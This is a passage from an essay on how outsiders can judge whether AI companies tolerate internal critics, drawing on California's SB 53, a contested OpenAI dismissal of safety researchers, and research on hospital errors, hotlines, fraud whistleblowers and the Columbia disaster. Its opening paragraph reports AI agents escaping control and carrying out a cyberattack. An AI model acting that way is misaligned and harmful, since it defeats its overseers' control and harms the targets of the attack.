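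Whether the Hugging Face attack revealed a catastrophic danger is debatable. AI agents escaped control and carried out a cyberattack, which are two of the kinds of conduct the act mentions. No deaths or billion-dollar losses are known, but an employee could argue that the next attack might be much worse. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing and missed or ignored signs weeks earlier that agents had escaped. If the state proves this, an employee could more easily show reasonable cause for alarm. But the state sued under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, and its account of the attack does not explain why OpenAI dismissed three people ten weeks later.

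If one of them showed that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would need strong evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A general statement about sensitive information would not be enough, and how OpenAI had treated other staff who broke the same rules would matter a great deal. On the public facts, none of the three has an obvious claim under SB 53. Balesni seems closest to having one, but that claim depends on messages that no outsider has read. Other laws may still protect them, and OpenAI could have treated them unfairly without breaking any law.

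### Can obeying the law show virtue?

Immanuel Kant argued that a shopkeeper who charges every customer a fair price because honesty is good for business is not acting with moral worth. One could say the same of a company that leaves its critics alone because it fears a lawsuit. If only motive counts, laws like SB 53 make a company's character harder to judge, since they give good and bad companies the same reason to behave well.

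The objection is sound for conduct that the law spells out. A monthly update shows an anonymous reporter that the company obeys the law, but not whether it values her report. However, the law leaves many choices to the company, and outsiders can examine those. SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to open its hotline to contractors or to accept concerns about less than catastrophic harm, but OpenAI does both. On the other hand, AIWI noticed that only OpenAI's European appendix includes a promise to obtain a reporter's consent before revealing her identity. OpenAI could promise the same in California, so this protection looks like mere compliance.

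No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to publish a whistleblowing policy, and publishing one gave critics a standard to hold each company to. OpenAI published its policy after the scandal over its exit agreements. AIWI praises Anthropic as the first to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That praise is slightly generous, because Anthropic's policy appeared two weeks before SB 53 took effect and AIWI had been campaigning for publication since July.

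Anthropic also supported SB 53 while it was still a bill. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists two business groups as opposed and three more as opposed unless the bill was amended. According to Transformer, no individual AI company openly opposed it, but companies can leave opposition to trade groups. A company's support for a law that will restrict it is some evidence of a good motive, but the evidence is weaker here because SB 53 was milder than its predecessor, SB 1047, which covered more workers and which the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic had criticised SB 1047's whistleblower provisions. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

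Some companies have resisted even voluntary openness. One, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign for published policies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that the federal labour board ruled some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegal. Meta's action against Wynn-Williams shows that a company can also suppress criticism by enforcing a contract. Google DeepMind and xAI are harder to assess because SB 53 requires them to inform their employees, but not the public, about employees' rights, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they comply.

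Motive matters partly because it affects how long good conduct will last. Fear of a lawsuit can persist after an open-minded manager leaves, whereas many companies' good intentions do not. In Baddorf and McKay's terms, a disposition based on this fear may be quite stable but will not be broad, because it operates only where a court would act. It may still be a limited version of the virtue if hearing criticism is a skill like vigilance.

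Obeying the law may also change managers' motives. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, and managers who have to answer anonymous critics every month might come to expect criticism and find some of it useful. Or they might just learn to write bland updates. An outsider could look for evidence of their motives in cases the law does not cover. Suppose a contractor tells an OpenAI manager over lunch that a safety test is too weak, and the company repeats the test, delays the release by two weeks and renews her contract. Fear of SB 53 cannot explain that response, because the law does not protect contractors.

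## What reports and silence reveal: evidence from other organisations

AI companies publish almost nothing about how many concerns their employees raise or what happens to the people who raise them. Researchers have collected such data elsewhere, from hospital wards to the largest companies on the American stock market. Frequent criticism may mean that a company has many faults, or that its staff feel able to mention them. This difficulty has come up with every AI company so far, and the research is relevant to it.

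### The hospital teams with more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson joined Harvard researchers who were counting medication errors in hospitals. She expected fewer errors in units with good managers and good working relationships, but she found more. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 paper of the same title.

Trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days. Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied. Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have more errors, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly.

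Edmondson's explanation was that the investigators could count only the errors they detected, and they detected more where people were willing to talk. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the questionnaires, observed each unit and ranked the eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes. Except in one unit, the ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

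The correlation between good coaching and errors also depended on how the investigators learned of the errors. It was 0.79 for errors they knew about only because somebody had volunteered them. For errors that chart review also found, it was 0.31, which could easily be chance. If good managers caused mistakes, the correlation should have been strong in both groups.

Edmondson's study covered eight units, a very small sample. Answers to one of the survey's most direct questions, whether people hold your mistakes against you, had no statistically significant link with the error rates. Edmondson accepted that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors that became known.

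Some later nursing research suggests the opposite. Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed 1,685 nurses in 125 units and found that units with stronger safety habits reported fewer medication errors. In *The relationship between patient safety culture and patient safety competency*, each one-point rise in nurses' comfort with speaking up was associated with 48 per cent lower odds of medication errors. Neither study repeats Edmondson's exactly, since hers correlated staff's opinions of their managers with errors that outside investigators had looked for. But they show that her result does not always hold.

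The findings can be reconciled if openness both reduces the number of errors and increases the share that people report. For example, a unit whose staff are afraid to speak up might make 40 errors and report a quarter of them, or 10. An open unit might make 20 errors and report four-fifths of them, or 16, and so look worse than the first. If the open unit learns from those reports and cuts its errors to 10, it will report 8 at the same rate and look better than the first. The number of reports therefore means little without a rough idea of how many problems there were.

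Edmondson's study also casts doubt on whether openness is a trait of whole organisations. Units in the same hospital, under the same rules and executives, differed greatly in how open they were. "It's not an 'organizational culture' effect," she says in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. She attributes it instead to small work groups, typically of four to twenty people. If AI companies resemble hospitals in this respect, an outspoken alignment team is weak evidence about how the same company treats the engineers who train its models.

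### Two million hotline reports

Company hotlines allow a similar test on a far larger scale. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were lower. This is consistent with the idea that companies with many reports deal with their problems early.

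The effects are modest but useful. In an earlier article based on 1.2 million reports, Stubben and Welch (2018) compared companies that differed by one standard deviation in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth. The heavier user had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to regulators, although one would expect more of them if these companies simply had more wrongdoing.

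This is good evidence against treating frequent hotline reports as a bad sign, but weaker evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Companies that used them heavily also tended to be older and more profitable. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences, but well-run companies may still both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for reasons that have little to do with the hotline. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems, and the researchers could not read what employees had written.

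The reports also do not much resemble a warning about a dangerous AI model. About 55 per cent concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8 per cent workplace safety and less than 1 per cent accounting. An engineer who thinks a safety test is too weak will usually tell her manager, so hotline records will not include her concern.

Fast-growing companies used their hotlines less, as did companies whose rules protect managers from shareholders. Leading AI companies have been growing extremely fast, so they would probably receive few reports even if their staff had plenty to report.

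For a report to lead to action, managers also have to believe it. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues analysed more than two million reports and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand reports than on firsthand ones. This is surprising, and somewhat discouraging for an engineer reporting a failed test she ran herself. Managers may discount firsthand reports because the people making them often have a stake in the outcome, particularly in complaints about a boss.

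### What happens to people who expose fraud

Employees who help expose their company take much greater risks than those who call its hotline. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009). They collected shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to find out who first exposed it. Among the cases that the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent.

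The researchers credited only the person or organisation that started the exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the whistleblower. They did not count insiders like her, who warn their own managers or add details later, so the 17 per cent figure probably understates how much employees contribute.

Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said that the company had fired them, pressed them to resign or significantly changed their duties. Many moved to another industry, and often to another town. But the sample is small. The employee stayed anonymous in 37 per cent of the 27 employee cases (45 per cent in the paper's introduction), which leaves about 17 named people, about 14 of whom reported a penalty. These penalties are also the employees' own allegations. However, the researchers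 note that the people who came forward probably expected to suffer less than those who kept quiet, so the figure may understate the usual harm from coming forward.

The 82 per cent figure also concerns companies accused of serious fraud, which have an unusually strong reason to get rid of a witness. Retaliation seems less common in ordinary workplaces. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, quoted by the CFA Institute, 22 per cent of American workers who had reported wrongdoing said they had experienced retaliation. Most of them had presumably reported much smaller matters, and to their own employer. Neither figure can be assumed to apply to how AI companies treat critics.

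Money seems to encourage employees to come forward more than legal protection does. Under American law, a person who exposes fraud against the government can collect between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. These rewards are most often available in health care, where employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies more protection from dismissal but no reward, and their share of exposures then fell from 18 to 13 per cent. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job is little comfort to employees who are shunned by colleagues and no longer promoted. Their data cover only about two years after the act, and auditors were becoming more active at the same time, so the act may have helped more than the fall suggests. Still, the finding is a reason to expect only limited effects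 from laws that mainly forbid retaliation, such as California's.

### Why most people say nothing

In the same 2011 survey, 45 per cent of workers had seen wrongdoing, and 65 per cent of those had reported it. Among a thousand workers, that makes about 290 who reported something, of whom about 64 said they suffered retaliation. About 160 others saw something and did not report it, and 46 per cent of them, or about 72 people, gave fear of retaliation as a reason. Slightly more people therefore kept quiet at least partly out of fear than said they were punished for reporting, and an outsider who counts only punished critics will miss the people who kept quiet.

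Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* offers a theory of how a whole organisation falls silent. Managers dislike bad news, especially from subordinates, whose criticism they find less accurate and more threatening than criticism from above. Many also tacitly assume that employees are selfish, that senior managers know best and that disagreement is unhealthy. So they ask for few opinions, consult people who are likely to agree with them, and dismiss objections to their plans as resistance to change. Employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Managers may then take the lack of objections as agreement.

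Most of this is theory, and they give only weak evidence for it. They found that 85 per cent of the working business students they interviewed had felt unable to raise a concern at work. The Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* reports the same percentage from a 2003 study in which Milliken, Morrison and a colleague interviewed only 40 people. Nearly everyone has kept quiet about something at work, so a question this broad cannot distinguish a company that frightens its staff from a normal one.

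According to the theory, staff can be afraid to speak up in a company that has never retaliated against anybody. An employee who voices dissent may later miss an expected promotion for an unrelated reason, and colleagues who hear the story secondhand may conclude that the company punishes critics. Managers may honestly say that nobody has anything to fear, but they will have to do more than say it, because employees who distrust a system are slow to trust it again.

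Whether employees speak, and to whom, depends on more than fear. Kaptein (2009), in *From Inaction to External Whistleblowing*, surveyed 5,065 Americans working for organisations with at least 200 employees. They rated their employer's ethical culture on eight dimensions and said how they would respond to wrongdoing: do nothing, confront the wrongdoer, tell a manager, call a hotline or tell somebody outside. Employees who could discuss ethical problems freely and expected the company to punish wrongdoers were more inclined to tell a manager and less inclined to go outside or do nothing.

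Kaptein found that the more visible employees said wrongdoing was inside their organisation, the more inclined they were to do nothing about it or to report it externally. He suggests that people see little point in telling managers what those managers already know. An AI company that lets everyone read its incident reports may therefore get fewer warnings from staff about those incidents, and this alone would not show that staff are afraid to speak up.

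These are intentions, and people are probably braver in questionnaires than at work. The same people rated the culture and predicted their own behaviour, so contented employees may have given favourable answers to both. Kaptein's model accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation in people's willingness to tell a manager, but less than 6 per cent of the variation in their willingness to report outside the organisation. Whether an employee goes to a journalist evidently depends mostly on factors that the model doesn't include.

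Kaptein (2020), in *How Much You See Is How You Respond*, adds that employees who see unethical behaviour more often are less inclined to report it internally and more inclined to report it externally. Disclosures to outsiders may therefore be a bad sign about a company even though internal reports are often a good one.

### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, traced how NASA had come to accept such strikes even though nobody had forbidden staff to object.

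In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster rocket on another flight. The first recommendation was to class this as an "in-flight anomaly", as NASA had done with every earlier loss of foam from that spot. The shuttle programme instead classed it as an "action", a less serious category, with a deadline after the next launch. At the review before that launch, managers hardly questioned an argument that the foam was no threat to safety, and accepted it. Linda Ham, who would chair the team managing Columbia's last flight, was there and did not challenge the argument. Neither did Ron Dittemore, who ran the shuttle programme. Five days after Columbia took off, Ham looked at the argument again and wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Even then, her main worry was whether NASA could justify the next launch.

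Engineers wanted photographs of the damaged wing in orbit. The board's account of the flight, which Spaceflight Now reproduced, lists three separate requests for pictures and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. One official who received a request agreed to explore the possibility, but NASA never got the pictures.

The schedule explains much of this. NASA's headquarters had set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for a section of the space station, and kept it even though the programme's managers expected by December 2002 to be one or two months late. Managers praised workers for each spare day they found, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that nobody wanted to say that NASA could not make the date. In its chapter on the organisation, the board also wrote that "the silence of Program-level safety processes undermined oversight". Rocha (2011)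 later summarised the lessons for NASA's staff in *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence Communication Breakdown*.

Each objection became weaker as it moved through NASA. A recommendation became a task with a later deadline, a manager's doubt became a private email, and a request for pictures became something an official would look into. An outsider looking for signs of suppressed dissent at NASA in January 2003 would have found no gagging clause or petition, and probably no dismissed critic. The engineers were fairly safe from retaliation and people heard them up to a point, but what they said did not affect the decision.

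An inquiry into a disaster will always find warnings that people should have heeded, but a similar search of a successful programme would also find many. The board's case is stronger than most because it found the same faults in the loss of the shuttle Challenger 17 years earlier. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's list of what was missing both times, which includes "concerns not voiced". At an AI company with a fixed release date, staff who pride themselves on meeting it could leave objections unvoiced in much the same way.

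### Why an open company may have more public critics

A little arithmetic with invented figures shows how visible criticism can mislead. An open company deals with problems early, so only 2 serious concerns arise there each year, but its staff talk freely and each concern becomes public with probability 0.6. A closed company has 6 serious concerns a year, and each becomes public with probability 0.1. The expected numbers of public criticisms are

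- open: 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 a year
- closed: 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 a year

Newspaper readers will see twice as much criticism of the open company, which has a third as many problems. A year without any criticism therefore suggests that a company is closed. The open company has such a year with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the closed one with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If a company initially seemed equally likely to be open or closed, a silent year should lower the estimated chance that it is open from 50 per cent to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.53), or about 23 per cent.

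The conclusion depends on the closed company keeping most of its concerns private. If each became public with probability 0.2, the two companies would attract equal criticism, and above that the closed one would attract more. Kaptein's surveys also give reason to doubt the 0.6, since employees who trust their managers intend to take problems to them rather than to the public. So do figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which found that 83 per cent of people who reported to its whistleblower hotline had first raised the matter inside their company.

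Frequent criticism suggests an open company when it comes from serving employees who use their own names and carry on working there, as Evan Hubinger did at Anthropic. The 0.6 is plausible for this kind of criticism, but much less plausible for leaks and reports to regulators. Those often mean that somebody raised the problem internally first without success, so frequent leaks and reports suggest a closed company.

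Retaliation is more informative than either. Say that an open company retaliates against a critic with probability 0.02 in any year, because even good companies have bad managers, and a closed one with probability 0.20. Starting again from even odds, a proven case leaves the chance that the company is open at

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20) ≈ 9 per cent.

But outsiders seldom see proof. More often they see a dismissal that the company attributes to misconduct and the critic attributes to revenge, as with the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. Companies of both kinds sometimes dismiss critics who really have broken the rules. If that adds 0.05 to each probability, and outsiders cannot tell such dismissals from retaliation, a contested case leaves the chance at

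(0.02 + 0.05) / (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.07 / 0.32 ≈ 22 per cent.

A contested dismissal lowers the chance that the company is open to well below 50 per cent, so it would be a mistake to ignore one merely because nobody can prove the motive. But the chance is still more than one in five.

Good behaviour is weaker evidence than retaliation. After a year with no retaliation, the chance that the company is open rises to only 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80), or 55 per cent, because even the closed company retaliates in only one year in five. Five such years in a row would raise it to about 73 per cent.

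### What the arithmetic leaves out

These calculations treat events as independent, but real events are often linked. If we counted OpenAI's three dismissals as three separate pieces of evidence, we would apply the last calculation three times and put the chance that the company is open at about 2 per cent. If a single investigation led to all three, they provide little more evidence than one dismissal would, and the chance stays near 22 per cent. The five good years may be linked too, because one tolerant executive may explain them all.

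Newspapers also don't report everything that happens. If journalists were equally likely to learn of a contested dismissal at the open company and the closed one, publicity would make no difference to the result. But a closed company may pay its former employees to keep quiet, or threaten them, as OpenAI's exit agreements once did. If outsiders hear of 90 per cent of the open company's contested dismissals and only 30 per cent of the closed one's, the chance that the company is open rises from 22 to about 46 per cent. On those figures, outsiders can infer almost nothing from a well-known dismissal about whether the company is open. Coverage also depends on a company's fame, since a dispute that would make headlines around the world at OpenAI might not get a paragraph at a small start-up.

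The number of critics also affects the chance of a dispute. A company with 10,000 employees will dismiss more people for misconduct than one with 500, and a company that hires many outspoken safety researchers will sooner or later dismiss one. Comparing disputes per critic would be fairer than comparing disputes per company. Companies also can't simply be classed as open or frightened, because teams within the same organisation can differ. Edmondson found both open and frightened units within the same hospital.

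### Staged openness

Companies also learn what outsiders look for. Once outsiders treat a tolerated critic as evidence of openness, a closed company has a reason to tolerate one, preferably somebody famous whose criticisms are general. It can also hold question-and-answer sessions with the chief executive, publish a whistleblowing policy and endorse an open letter. Its managers can still keep an obscure engineer off the next important project for objecting to a particular release. In the example above, a closed company that let through enough harmless criticism to double its public total would look the same as the open one.

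There is good evidence that reporting channels can exist mainly for show. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, sent four inquiries about supposed misconduct, including bribery and harassment, to each of nearly 250 companies. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line, an email address that rejected messages or a link to the wrong website. About 10 per cent did not respond promptly. Some of this was surely carelessness rather than deceit, but a company that relied on its hotline would presumably notice a disconnected line. Companies can also ignore the reports they receive. Soltes notes that officers at the bank Wells Fargo received numerous hotline reports that staff were creating fraudulent customer accounts, and did nothing about them.

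The number of reports is just as easy to manipulate. Stubben and Welch met compliance officers whose executives had set a goal of zero reports, which a company can reach by not telling its staff that the hotline exists. If regulators began to reward high numbers instead, companies could raise them by urging staff to report trivial problems such as broken chairs.

Pretending to be open carries risks, however, and some signs of openness are harder to fake than others. If a company publicly invites criticism and then ignores its employees, they can quote the invitation back to it. A company can publish a policy in an afternoon, but it cannot pretend to have postponed a release, because its customers would notice.

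### Better measures

Outsiders could learn more from several other measures than from the amount of public criticism. All of them need some cooperation from the company or from somebody with access to its records, and a determined company could exploit a weakness in most of them.

| Measure | What it would show | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential staff survey by an outside body | How many people held back a serious concern last year, and why | Urging staff to give favourable answers |
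| Time taken to answer a concern | Whether anyone deals with concerns before the decision | Fast replies with nothing in them |
| Decisions changed | How often a concern led to a new test, a delay or a cancelled release | Counting changes it had already planned |
| Later careers of people who raised concerns | Slow penalties as well as dismissals | Comparing them with the wrong colleagues |
| Unannounced test reports | Whether the channel works | Spotting the tests and treating them specially |
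| Share of known problems that staff had reported | Whether people speak up about what they see | Limiting which problems outsiders can find |

The survey should ask about particular events ("In the past year, did you decide not to mention a safety problem?") rather than whether people feel free to speak. General questions tend to get general answers, as the figure of 85 per cent for silent business students suggests. Response times should be reported for the slowest tenth of warnings as well as on average, because an average of four days can hide one warning that went unanswered until after the launch. The number of changed decisions should appear alongside the number of reasoned refusals, since even a company that listens well will sometimes refuse.

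Dyck and colleagues compared the careers of 17 reporters who had exposed a fraud with those of 154 other reporters who held the same positions at the same publications, checking where each was one and three years later. An independent evaluator could do the same for engineers who had filed safety reports. Such a comparison would also help detect pretexts, which are hard to recognise in a single case. But gathering enough critics would take years, and a small company might never have enough.

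The last measure in the table comes closest to solving Edmondson's problem of telling errors from reports of errors. Suppose evaluators search the technical records of two companies and find, at each, 20 serious incidents that employees must have seen. Staff had already reported 15 of them at the first company and 4 at the second. The evaluators can conclude that the second company has a worse culture because they counted the incidents without relying on anyone's willingness to speak. METR already has some of the access to Anthropic that this would require.

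Evaluators should collect these figures for each team where possible, since a company-wide average could hide one frightened team among many contented ones. Team figures make confidentiality harder to protect, because in a team of six everybody can guess who gave the unhappy answer. An evaluator could reduce this risk by publishing only how widely the teams differ, and telling senior managers which part of the company has a problem without showing them any team's answers.
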